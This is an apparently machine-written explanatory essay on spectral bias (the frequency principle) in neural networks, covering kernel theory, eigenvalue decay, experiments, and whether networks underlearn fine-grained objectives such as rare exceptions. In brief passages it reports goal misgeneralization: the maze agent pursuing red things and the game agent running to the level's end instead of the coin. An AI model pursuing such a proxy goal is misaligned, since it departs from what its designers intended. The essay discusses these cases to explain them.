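# Spectral Bias and the Frequency Principle: Can Neural Networks Learn Objectives That Turn on Fine Distinctions?

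## What the frequency of a function is, and how it bears on objectives

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the smooth, slowly varying part of a target before the rapidly varying part. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. Zhi-Qin John Xu and his co-authors independently observed the same tendency and called it the frequency principle. A later review, *Overview Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias in Deep Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2024), treats the two names as equivalent. Spectral bias is a form of simplicity bias, the broader tendency of training to arrive at simple solutions, with simplicity measured here as smoothness.

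The finding bears on objectives because much of what people want from a trained system depends on small differences in its input. A prescription for 1.0 mg and one for 10 mg look nearly alike, but a system that checks prescriptions has to treat them very differently. If training fits the broad shape of a rule long before its fine detail, the system may end up with a coarser rule than its makers intended. Whether that follows depends on what "frequency" and "objective" mean, and each has several meanings.

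### A network as a function, and how training changes it

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The input may be a single number, the pixel values of an image, or a text encoded as numbers. Layers of simple units transform it into an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum. Much of the theory of spectral bias concerns a rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With one input and one output, the graph of a ReLU network is a continuous line of straight segments. Conversely, as Rahaman and colleagues point out, any continuous function made of straight pieces, however jagged, can be reproduced exactly by some ReLU network. A large enough network can therefore match a very jagged target, and the open question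 is which of the functions it can represent will be found by training, and in what order.

A network is trained on examples of a target function, the input-output rule it should reproduce. The residual at each input is the difference between the target and the network's current output. The usual loss in this literature is the average of the squared residuals. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

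The smallest case has one weight, w, and the output w times x. Suppose the only training example has x = 2 and a target output of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the residual is 4 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8, and the output becomes 3.6. The residual falls to 2.4, then to 1.44 and 0.86 over the next two steps. Each step removes 40 per cent of what remains. If the example had been at x = 1, the same step size would have removed only 10 per cent each time, because the output there responds less to a change in w.

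Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and their residuals do not shrink as neatly as in the toy case. But here too, some parts of a residual shrink faster than others, depending on how strongly changes in the weights affect the corresponding part of the output. Spectral bias is the claim that the low-frequency parts shrink faster than the high-frequency parts.

### Slow waves and fast waves

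To state that claim exactly one needs a way of dividing a function into smooth and rapid parts, and Fourier analysis supplies it. Almost any curve of practical interest is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, each with its own height and starting point. Take

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.3 sin(20x)

as x runs from 0 to 2π. The first term rises and falls once over that range. The second completes twenty cycles and is less than a third as tall, so the graph is one broad swell covered in ripples. The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes over a fixed stretch of input, and a function counts as high-frequency to the extent that fast waves contribute to it. In the phrase of Rahaman and colleagues, low-frequency functions "vary globally without local fluctuations".

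The Fourier transform finds the waves that make up a curve from the curve alone. For each candidate frequency k, it multiplies the curve by a wave of that frequency and averages the product over the range. The average is proportional to the height of that wave in the curve, and it is zero if the curve contains no such wave, because the positive and negative products cancel. For f, the averages at k = 1 and k = 20 are in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and all others are zero. Researchers can apply the transform to a network's output at any point in training and compare the result with the target's at each frequency. A network that had learned exactly sin(x) would have a relative error of zero at frequency 1 and 100 per cent at frequency 20.

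A network that learned only the slow wave would still look successful by mean squared error. The average of f² is 0.545, of which the slow wave contributes 0.5 and the fast wave 0.045, so learning the slow wave alone removes about 92 per cent of the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. But the fast wave dominates the curve's local behaviour, because its slope reaches 6 while the slow wave's never exceeds 1. It can also change the answer when the sign of f decides a yes-or-no question. At x = 0.1 the slow wave and the full curve are both positive, but at x = 0.236 the slow wave is about +0.23 and the full curve about −0.07, so the network would give the wrong answer. Such errors occur only within about 0.3 of the points where the slow wave crosses zero, and they have little effect on a loss averaged over the whole range.

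A network can also miss the ripples because the training examples don't capture them, which is a separate problem from spectral bias. If the examples lie at twenty evenly spaced points starting from zero, sin(20x) equals zero at all of them, and the data are identical to data from sin(x) alone. No learning method could recover the fast wave from such a sample. Spectral bias occurs when the examples do contain the rapid variation and the network still fits it late.

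The same idea applies to functions of many inputs, but computing all their frequencies becomes impossible. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a function of 784 variables, one for each pixel, and a wave in that space has a direction as well as a frequency. Xu and colleagues note that sampling just two points along each axis of the frequency space would take 2 to the power 784 evaluations. Measurements on real data therefore rely on indirect methods, such as following a few chosen directions. Text is harder because words do not lie along a smooth axis. The nearest equivalent for strings of symbols is average sensitivity, the expected number of single-symbol changes that would flip the output.

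### Three things called frequency

The frequency in "spectral bias" is a property of the input-output rule, and it describes how fast the output changes as the input changes. Xu and colleagues call it response frequency and warn that readers often confuse it with image frequency, which describes a single picture. A picture is itself a function from grid positions to brightness. A picture of a blank wall has only the lowest image frequency, and sharp edges and fine texture add high ones.

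A score can depend on high image frequencies yet have a low response frequency, or the reverse. Suppose a program multiplies a picture's pixels alternately by +1 and −1, in a checkerboard pattern, and adds up the results. This score depends only on the finest detail in the image, which is the highest image frequency. But it is a weighted sum of the pixel values and doesn't oscillate as they change, so its response frequency is very low. Now suppose the score is sin(50b), where b is the picture's average brightness from 0 to 1. This score doesn't depend on detail, but it swings up and down about eight times as the picture goes from black to white.

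So "low frequencies first" does not mean that a classifier learns blurry shapes before texture. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports that classifiers can come to rely on particular sets of image frequencies, high as well as low, that help separate the classes. Image frequency and function frequency do interact. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) trained classifiers on small photographs with artificial waves added to the labels, and found that the networks learned a wave most readily when it ran along directions of low image frequency. They could not determine the cause. It may be only that natural photographs vary most in those directions, but the networks' convolutional design may also contribute.

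Word frequency, how often a word occurs in ordinary text, is a separate concept. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard datasets, when the inference is valid, the verb in the conclusion tends to be more common than the verb in the premise, partly because general verbs are more common than specific ones ("whisper" implies "talk"). The models relied on this pattern. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 74.0 on items that fitted the pattern and 61.7 on items that reversed it, where chance is 50. Fine-tuning on one inference dataset raised the first score to 85.2 but the second only to 62.5.

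That bias is real and has a similar name, but it is not evidence for or against spectral bias. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, yet inserting it can reverse the correct answer, while inserting a rare technical term may change nothing. Applying a result about one of these frequencies to another requires a further argument or experiment.

### What "objective" can mean

A shop wants an assistant to refund anything bought in the last thirty days, except opened software. The messages "I'd like to return unopened software" and "I'd like to return opened software" differ by two letters but call for opposite replies. An objective is fine-grained when, as here, a slight difference in the input can change the correct response. A smooth stand-in for this objective drops the exception and refunds anything bought in the last thirty days. If opened software makes up one return in a hundred,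 the stand-in is right 99 times out of 100.

The shop's rule can be an objective in three senses. In the first, it is the loss or reward that gradient descent optimises when it adjusts the assistant. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the base objective. People write it down or supply it through examples, and they can make its distinctions as fine as they like.

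Often nobody can write the reward down, so a second network learns to supply it. A reward model learns from human or other judgements to score outputs, and its scores serve as the reward for further training. A value function, in reinforcement learning, estimates the reward still to come from a given state or action. The scores from such a network also define an objective, which may differ from the one its makers intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how learned rewards can encode ways of reaching a goal as well as the goal itself, and shows that a value function used as a reward can go wrong for the same reason. For example, a position near the exit of a maze has high value, so an agent rewarded for being in valuable positions has some reason to stay there.

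The remaining sense of "objective" is the goal that the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues one. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimizer" for systems that search internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion. When a trained network does this, they call its criterion the mesa-objective. Many systems have no such criterion. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without pursuing anything. A mesa-objective need not match the base objective. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and it may come out of training pursuing red things. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an actual case in which a video game agent earned reward only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had nearly always been during training.

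Neither case is an instance of spectral bias. In the maze, both goals fit the training data equally well, so there was no error left to correct, just as twenty badly placed points cannot distinguish sin(x) from f. Spectral bias could affect the refund rule if the training examples include opened software, because the network might then learn the exception late or never, even though the data show it.

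Measurements of spectral bias apply directly to a training target and to a reward model's scores, since both are input-output functions. They do not apply directly to a mesa-objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define by a system's internal workings rather than its behaviour. Going from "the network fits smooth functions first" to "the system will have smooth goals" therefore requires an inference.

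### Which goals are possible, and which goals training produces

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended what he named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He allowed for some exceptions; for instance, a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and he noted in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to instil in practice. Which goals a given training method tends to produce is a narrower question that experiments can address. The thesis is compatible with gradient descent reaching some goals far more readily than others.

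Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares equally about every part of his future except future Tuesdays, to which he is wholly indifferent. Bostrom argues that such a man could be highly intelligent. Plotted against the date, the man's concern is constant except for a drop to zero every seventh day, which is a rapidly repeating pattern. A network trained to predict his concern from the date alone might output six-sevenths of the usual level for every day, which gives a modest error but misses the Tuesday exception entirely. If the input also includes the day of the week, the exception depends only on whether that day is Tuesday, and a very smooth function can capture it.

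Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real objectives. One view is that networks underlearn fine-grained objectives, because the error at high frequencies can stay appreciable after the loss has nearly stopped falling, as *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes. Another is that learning is only delayed, and that designers can remove the delay, for example with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input fed to the network in place of the raw numbers. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes these features as standard in some applications. A third view is that we can infer little about goals from smoothness in the input, since the order of learning depends on how the data represent the world. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a case in which changing the features makes a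 network learn a higher frequency before the low ones.

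## What networks fit first, and why gradient descent works that way

Proponents of all three views accept the same basic measurements of how a network's error shrinks at each frequency. They also agree on the explanation for very wide networks, because it follows from a few lines of algebra. They disagree about networks that the algebra does not describe, and about how much a delay in fitting a frequency matters.

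### Sums of sine waves

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the target's frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues summed ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. Even the fastest wave had four points per cycle, so the data contained the rapid variation. Every 100 training steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared its magnitude at each of the ten frequencies with the target's. They averaged the results over ten runs, shifting the waves by random amounts each time.

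In one version all ten waves had the same height, and the network fitted the slower ones first. In another, the heights rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so at the start the fastest wave accounted for about 26 per cent of the squared error and the slowest for about 0.25 per cent. The network still fitted the slower waves first, which shows that training was not simply removing the largest errors first.

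Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily a trained network loses each wave. They took a network that had fitted a similar sum, moved its weights a small distance in a random direction, and measured how much of each wave remained. Across 100 random directions, the fast waves lost far more of their height than the slow ones. They interpret this to mean that a fast wave depends on precise coordination among many weights, so only a small region of weight settings produces it. If that holds for larger networks, a fine distinction may be easier to lose as well as slower to learn. But the experiment doesn't show how further training would affect such a distinction, because training does not move weights at random.

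These networks trained for 80,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size for each weight separately. The theory below assumes plain gradient descent. The order of learning is evidently the same with Adam, but the speeds may differ from those the theory predicts.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

When a network's inputs are hundreds of pixels, researchers have to measure frequency indirectly. They can, for example, add a wave of known frequency to the target and see when the network learns it. Rahaman and colleagues used MNIST images of two digits, with a target of 0 for one digit and 1 for the other, and added β sin(k‖x‖) to each target. Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, β is the height of the wave and k is its frequency. They trained the network on the altered targets and measured its error on other images against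 the original targets.

A low-frequency wave added to the training targets hurt performance, and a larger amplitude hurt it more, because the network fitted the wave along with the digits. A high-frequency wave did little harm at first. The error on clean targets fell early in training to a minimum that hardly depended on the wave's amplitude, then rose as the network began to fit the wave.

To see what the network had learned at that minimum, they repeated the test with a different kind of noise, built from functions that range from smooth to rapidly varying over the digit images, with the most weight on the rapidly varying ones. The network matched the clean target at about step 200, when its error on clean targets was also lowest, and learned the rapidly varying components afterwards.

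In this experiment the delay was useful because the fast wave in the target was noise. But gradient descent works only from the residual, which looks the same whether it comes from noise or from a real exception to a rule. If the fast wave had been part of the rule, stopping at step 200 would have lost it.

Xu and his co-authors measured frequency more directly, along a single direction in the space of images. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), by Xu, Zhang and Xiao, uses the first principal component, the direction in which the training images vary most. The paper follows a fully connected network and a convolutional one, which scans an image with small filters, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both networks captured the low-frequency peaks first. *Frequency Principle* (2019), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, reports the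 same order for VGG16, a much larger convolutional network. These results confirm the order of learning on real images. However, one direction out of several hundred captures only a small part of the function, and along it the labels of both datasets consist mostly of low frequencies. The results are therefore little evidence of how a network would treat a real dataset whose labels depended heavily on high frequencies.

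Xu and colleagues also pointed out that most standard iterative methods for solving equations numerically, such as the Jacobi method, work in the opposite order and remove high-frequency errors fastest. So the order must come from something about neural networks rather than from correcting errors in small steps.

They also argued that the ordering explains why networks generalise well on most real data and badly on the parity function. This function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns whether the number of ones is even. Changing any one symbol flips the answer, so the function's average sensitivity equals the length of the string, the highest value possible. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that parity functions are to strings what sine waves are to curves. The parity of a single symbol is the slowest wave and the parity of the whole string is the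 fastest. If networks lean towards smooth functions, we would expect them to do well on smooth targets and badly on parity. It is a stronger claim that this leaning is the main reason for deep learning's success, and Belis and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran the most thorough tests on image classifiers. They blended each CIFAR-10 label with a uniform distribution over the ten classes, and varied the strength of the blend as a wave across the space of images. A network that had learned the wave would do better on new images with blended labels than on the same images with clean ones. The networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost at once, but never fitted waves of high enough frequency in 250 passes through the data, the longest training tested. At an intermediate frequency, one network began to fit the wave only after about 150 passes.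 All six network designs showed this bias toward low frequencies, and making a network wider weakened it. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks would have learned the high-frequency waves with much longer training.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured how a classifier's output fluctuated as they gradually blended one photograph into another over 50 to 100 intermediate images. As training went on, the output became smoother between photographs of the same class but varied more rapidly between photographs of different classes, so training did not make the output less smooth everywhere. The gap between same-class and different-class pairs was wider in more accurate classifiers, whether the accuracy came from longer training, more data, a better design or better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

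So with training, a classifier varies more rapidly where the labels change and less rapidly where they stay the same, which is roughly what the target function requires. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the gap between the two also widened during training. Within-class frequency fell in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, but rose in CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention, though more slowly than the frequency between classes. One weakness of this measurement is that a half-and-half blend of two photographs does not look like a natural photograph, so a classifier may behave differently on it than on real images.

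### Why similar inputs are slow to separate

The explanation of spectral bias starts from the fact that a training step that corrects the output on one example also changes the output on others, because all the examples share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures the strength of this effect. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the slope of the output at x with respect to each weight times the slope at x′ with respect to the same weight. For the one-weight network of the previous section, whose output is w times x, the slope is x, so K(x, x′) = x x′. The kernel of an example with itself was 4 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 1, which is why each step removed 40 per cent of the residual in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

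Now suppose there are many examples and the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. Write r(x) for the residual at x and η for the step size. After one step of gradient descent, the output at x changes, to a good approximation, by

η × [K(x, x₁) r(x₁) + K(x, x₂) r(x₂) + … ],

with one term for each training example. Every example pulls on the output at x, in proportion to its own residual and to its kernel with x.

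Suppose the shop receives two messages, one about unopened software, which deserves a refund (target 1), and one about opened software, which does not (target 0). The messages are nearly identical, so suppose each has a kernel of 1 with itself and the two have a kernel of 0.9 with each other. If their residuals are r₁ and r₂, then in one step r₁ falls by η(r₁ + 0.9 r₂) and r₂ falls by η(0.9 r₁ + r₂). Adding these changes shows that the sum r₁ + r₂ falls by 1.9η times itself, while subtracting them shows that the difference r₁ − r₂ falls by only 0.1η times itself. The network therefore learns what the two messages have in common 19 times faster than what separates them.

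With a step size of 0.1 and outputs that start at zero, the outputs after ten steps are 0.49 for the unopened software and 0.39 for the opened. The network has learned that messages like these deserve a refund about half the time, but it barely distinguishes the two. The outputs are 0.82 and 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.98 and 0.02 after 300, so the network does learn the rule, but only after a long period of applying a smooth approximation to it.

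The same calculation works for any number of examples. The kernel values form a square table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each example. Its eigenvectors are the patterns of residual across the examples that keep their shape from step to step and only shrink, as the sum and the difference did above. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ, which sets its speed. If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the size of the residual along eigenvector i after t steps is

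aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(0) (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ ≈ aᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt).

The number of steps needed to shrink a pattern to a given fraction of its starting size is therefore proportional to 1/λᵢ. In very wide networks the kernel does stay nearly constant, because many small weight changes add up to a large change in the output. Researchers call this lazy training.

Spectral bias then means that the matrix has large eigenvalues for smooth patterns and small ones for rapidly varying patterns. This holds when the kernel is large for neighbouring inputs and falls off gradually with distance. Neighbouring examples in a smooth pattern have residuals of the same sign, so their effects on each other's predictions add up, while in a rapidly varying pattern the residuals have opposite signs and the effects nearly cancel.

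### How learning time grows with frequency

To turn this into numbers one needs the kernel of an actual network and some assumption about the inputs. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked them out for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are spread evenly over a circle or a sphere. For inputs separated by an angle θ, the kernel is

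K = (1 + cos θ)(π − θ) / 4π.

The kernel is largest when the inputs coincide. It falls to 94 per cent of that maximum at 10 degrees, 25 per cent at 90 degrees, and zero for opposite points. In the two-example calculation with this kernel, gradient descent learns the difference between two points 10 degrees apart about 31 times more slowly than what they share. For points 1 degree apart, it learns the difference about 350 times more slowly.

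For inputs on a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and at high frequencies their eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency. Suppose this law held exactly at every frequency. When the error at frequency 1 had shrunk to 37 per cent (e⁻¹) of its starting value, 99 per cent (e^(−0.01)) of the error at frequency 10 would remain, because the exponent there is a hundredth as large. Shrinking that error to 37 per cent would take 100 times as many steps.

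The exact eigenvalues of Basri and colleagues make the gap wider, because frequency 1 is faster than the simple law implies:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Steps needed, relative to frequency 1 | Error left when frequency 1 is at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 0.000255 | 887 | 99.9% |

The last row corresponds to the ripples in sin(x) + 0.3 sin(20x), the curve from the previous section. A network of this kind would take nearly 900 times as long to learn the ripples as to learn the swell. No eigenvalue in the table is zero, so the network would learn all of these waves if training continued long enough.

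Basri and colleagues tested the predicted law by training networks on one pure wave at a time and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. For a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, the number of passes grew as the wave's frequency k to the power 1.94. Two deeper networks, which the theory does not cover, gave powers of 1.94 and 2.11. With cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use, the power was 2.34. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, the theory predicts a power of 3, and they measured 2.87 for a shallow network and 3.13 for a deep one.

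The growth law is more reliable than any particular ratio calculated from it. In one demonstration, a network learning the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data but the whole sum only after about 22,000. The eigenvalues for those two frequencies differ by a factor of only about 15. A stricter standard for the full fit may account for part of the gap, but the formula clearly does not reliably predict how long an individual network will take to learn each frequency.

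How fast a network learns each frequency also depends on its design. The units described in the previous section add a constant to their weighted sum. Basri and colleagues showed that without this constant, a network with one hidden layer cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so it can learn cos 4θ but not cos 3θ. Low frequencies usually have larger eigenvalues, but the order depends on the kernel.

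Most networks have far more than two or three inputs. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) analysed the general case, again for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, with enough examples and width, the error along the leading eigenvectors shrinks at a rate set by their eigenvalues, whatever the target function. For inputs with D coordinates, spread evenly over a sphere, they also showed that the eigenvalues at frequency k fall no faster than about 1/k^D when k is much larger than D, and no faster than about 1/D^(k−1) when D is much larger than k, which is closer to practice.

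With D = 10, the first rate applies only to frequencies well above 10. Using it at low frequencies would overstate the slowdown, making frequency 2 take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times longer to learn than frequency 1. Integrating the kernel of Basri and colleagues directly for ten coordinates gives a factor of about 14 for frequency 2, rising steeply to about 300 for frequency 3.

With many inputs, frequency also measures how many inputs interact, so x₁x₂ has frequency 2 and x₁x₂x₃ has frequency 3. A rule that applies only when three conditions hold at once has a frequency-3 component, so a network learns the full rule later than the parts that depend on one condition at a time.

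Learning such components takes data as well as time. Cao and colleagues note that a network cannot be expected to learn more independent components than it has examples, and the number of components grows quickly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and with that many inputs there are more than 300,000 independent functions of frequency 2 alone, while the dataset has 60,000 training images. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so the problem is much less severe than the count suggests.

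Width has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues proved that a network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn its low-frequency components, and that widening it lets it learn higher frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues saw the same trend when they widened their image classifiers.

Real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and without that assumption the eigenvectors have no simple formula. Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 examples, with a target made of components at frequencies 1, 2 and 4. In separate tests, they placed three quarters of the examples in one hemisphere, drew the inputs from a lopsided cluster, and drew them from a mixture of three such clusters. The network still learned the lower frequencies first each time, and with evenly spread inputs it did so even when the higher-frequency components were larger. However, a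 later analysis by Basri's group, which Fridovich-Keil and colleagues summarise, found that learning is faster where examples are denser. An exception with only a few examples would then be slow to learn for that reason, in addition to any effect of its frequency.

### What the activation function contributes

The kernel varies gently because the network's units do. Each ReLU unit has a single kink, at the point where its sum turns positive, and the network can bend only at these kinks. To oscillate rapidly, it needs many kinks close together, with steep slopes that alternate in sign between them.

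Fourier analysis makes this precise. A triangle wave, made of straight lines and kinks, is a sum of sine waves with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, whose heights fall as 1, 1/9, 1/25. Rahaman and colleagues proved a more general result for ReLU networks of any width and depth. For a network with d inputs, the strength of waves at a high frequency k falls as 1/k to the power d + 1 in almost every direction. In a few special directions, perpendicular to the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, it can fall as slowly as 1/k². With one input, both rates are 1/k², the same as for the triangle wave.

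A network can still have strong high frequencies under the theorem, because the rates are multiplied by a factor whose upper limit is the number of linear pieces times the steepest slope of the function. The network can raise its high frequencies by adding pieces or steepening its slopes, but the size of its weights limits how steep the slopes can be. Gradient descent usually starts from small weights and enlarges them gradually, so Rahaman and colleagues argue that the network cannot fit high frequencies until its weights have grown.

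Two of their measurements support this. In the sine-wave experiment, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. In another experiment, they capped the size of the weights and trained networks to reproduce a single narrow spike, which contains all frequencies in equal strength. A tight cap kept the networks from fitting the high frequencies. Extra depth helped networks fit those frequencies much more than extra width did. The theorem describes a network with given weights, so using it to explain the order of learning relies on the observation that weights grow gradually.

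Other common activation functions are smoother than ReLU. Xu and colleagues attribute the ordering to this smoothness, and *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to deep networks in general, linking a network's smoothness to how quickly the loss falls off with frequency. A curve with no kinks or jumps, such as the S-shaped tanh function, has a spectrum that falls faster than any power of k. By this reasoning, a tanh network should learn high frequencies even more slowly than a ReLU network with weights of similar size.

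If the bias comes from the units, different units should change it, and recent work on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) supports this. Instead of using one fixed activation function, KANs learn a curve on each connection, built from short local bumps. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (Zeng, Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier theory showing that, for a KAN with one layer, the gap between the fastest and slowest learning speeds stays limited however fine the bumps are. In principle, such a network largely escapes spectral bias, but the proof assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of each other.

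A forecaster's inputs are correlated because each reading of a quantity resembles the one before. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 have a correlation matrix with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the same as in the refund example. Zeng and colleagues used an approximate analysis to show that a KAN's learning speeds spread apart as these eigenvalues do. On artificial time series, KANs became worse at fitting high frequencies as the correlation between readings rose. Converting the readings into cosine components first, which removes much of the correlation, substantially reduced the bias.

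Zeng and colleagues keep the 2019 explanation for conventional networks, in which each component of the error decays exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Their result implies that the bias depends on the network and its inputs together. Fourier features also work by changing the inputs, and Rahaman and colleagues found that the bias weakens when the data lie along a winding curve.

### When the network's features change

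The whole derivation depends on the kernel staying fixed, but in a network of ordinary width the kernel changes. As training proceeds, the hidden units come to respond to different things, which changes how much training on one example affects the network's output on another. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to lazy training and leave other cases for future work. Basri and colleagues found that their formulas also fitted deep networks, but these were simple networks learning single waves on a circle or a sphere, and they regard the relevance of lazy training to large practical systems as an open question.

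In the refund example, the two messages had a kernel of 0.9 because the network initially responded mainly to the words they share. Suppose that during training some hidden units became sensitive to whether the software was opened, and the kernel between the messages dropped to 0.1. The shared part would then have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the difference 0.9, so the network would learn the distinction almost as fast as the shared part. If the hidden units instead became more sensitive to the shared words, the kernel would rise towards 1 and the distinction would take even longer to learn. The fixed-kernel theory cannot predict which of these will happen, because it leaves out changes in the hidden units.

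The experiments on real classifiers partly fill the gap. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained ordinary networks whose features were free to change, and the networks still learned the low-frequency waves first. But those waves were added to the photographs and had nothing to do with what they showed, so training did not encourage features that would make the waves easy to learn. Training does encourage such features when a distinction matters throughout the data, as the difference between opened and unopened goods might for a shop.

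## The case that fine-grained objectives are underlearned

A very wide network would eventually learn every wave in the table above, but real training stops much earlier. This is one reason to think that networks underlearn fine-grained objectives. Another is that leaving out fine detail often adds almost nothing to the loss. "Objective" here means the training target, and the argument would need further steps to apply to a goal that a trained system pursues.

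### Training stops at a finite budget

In the wide networks that Basri and colleagues studied, learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so fitting twice the frequency takes four times as much training. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, learning time grows as the cube, so it takes eight times as much. Engineers stop training when the computing budget runs out or the loss stops improving, which may be before the network has fitted the high frequencies.

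An engineer watching the loss curve could reasonably conclude that a network had converged when it had learned almost none of the fine detail in its target. Take sin(x) + 0.3 sin(20x) again, and suppose that training stops when only 1 per cent of the slow wave's height is missing. The eigenvalues of Basri and colleagues imply that the network still lacks 99.5 per cent of the ripples' height. Training ten times as long would cut the remaining loss by about 9 per cent, which is less than 1 per cent of the starting loss.

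Researchers who solve differential equations with neural networks often run into this limit, because turbulent flows and light waves contain a wide range of frequencies. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) treats it as one of the main obstacles to making such solvers as dependable as classical ones. A shortage of data cannot explain the problem, because the loss measures how badly the network's output violates the equation, and a program can evaluate it at new points at every training step.

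For a network with tanh units, their review estimates that an error at frequency k contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−πk/2w), where w is the size of a unit's input weight. With w = 1, an error at frequency 10 contributes less than a millionth as much as an equal error at frequency 1. With w = 5, it contributes about 6 per cent as much. So while the weights are still small, the delay can be far longer than the square law implies.

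In their earlier comparison with the Jacobi method, Xu and colleagues trained a network to solve Poisson's equation in one dimension. The network's largest error fell steadily at first, then began to fluctuate. They got a better result in the same time by stopping training early and passing the network's output to the Jacobi method, which removes high-frequency errors fastest.

### Narrow exceptions are slow to learn and cheap to omit

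Suppose an input x runs from 0 to 1, and the target is 1 everywhere except on a stretch of width w, where it is 0. The sine waves that make up this gap have nearly equal amplitudes at low frequencies. The amplitudes fall to zero at a frequency of 1/w, and only weaker waves remain above it. A narrower gap therefore needs higher frequencies, and missing it adds less error, since a network that always returns 1 has a mean squared error of only w.

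Let w be 0.01, so that the exception covers one input in a hundred, like the opened software in the shop's refund rule. A network that has fitted every frequency up to 10 and none above returns about 0.79 in the middle of the gap, where the correct answer is 0. If the shop pays whenever the output exceeds one half, it will still refund opened software. The output drops to one half once the network has fitted frequencies up to about 25. To give the gap its full depth and clear edges, the network must fit frequencies up to about 100, which by the square law takes 100 times as much training as reaching frequency 10. Learning the gap lowers the mean squared error by less than 0.01, whereas a network that always returned 0 would start with an error of 0.99.

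Halving the width of the exception halves the loss that learning it would remove and quadruples the number of training steps needed, so the loss removed per step falls to an eighth.

An exception can be hard to separate from ordinary cases without being rare. If half of the shop's messages concerned opened software, the network would still be slow to separate them from the others, but the error would stay large until it did, so no engineer would stop training before then. The argument applies fully only when an exception is both close to ordinary cases in the input and rare in the data. A tenfold overdose meets both conditions because it looks almost the same as a normal prescription and seldom occurs. The training loss treats a missed overdose as one wrong answer among many, however much harm it would do in use.

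### Detail still missing when training ends

Image generators provide evidence that a gap between learning coarse and fine patterns can last. Flow matching trains a generator by mixing real pictures with random noise and having the network recover the picture from the mixture. The usual loss is the squared error at each pixel, with more weight on the less noisy mixtures. In *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*, Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026) trained a small network this way on synthetic images that contained only one coarse pattern and one fine one. The network quickly learned to produce the coarse pattern, but the fine one remained absent throughout training.

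They found a milder version of the same gap in a full-sized model trained on ImageNet. Its pictures had about 20 per cent too much power at low and middle frequencies, and nearly 60 per cent too little at the finest detail the pixel grid can carry.

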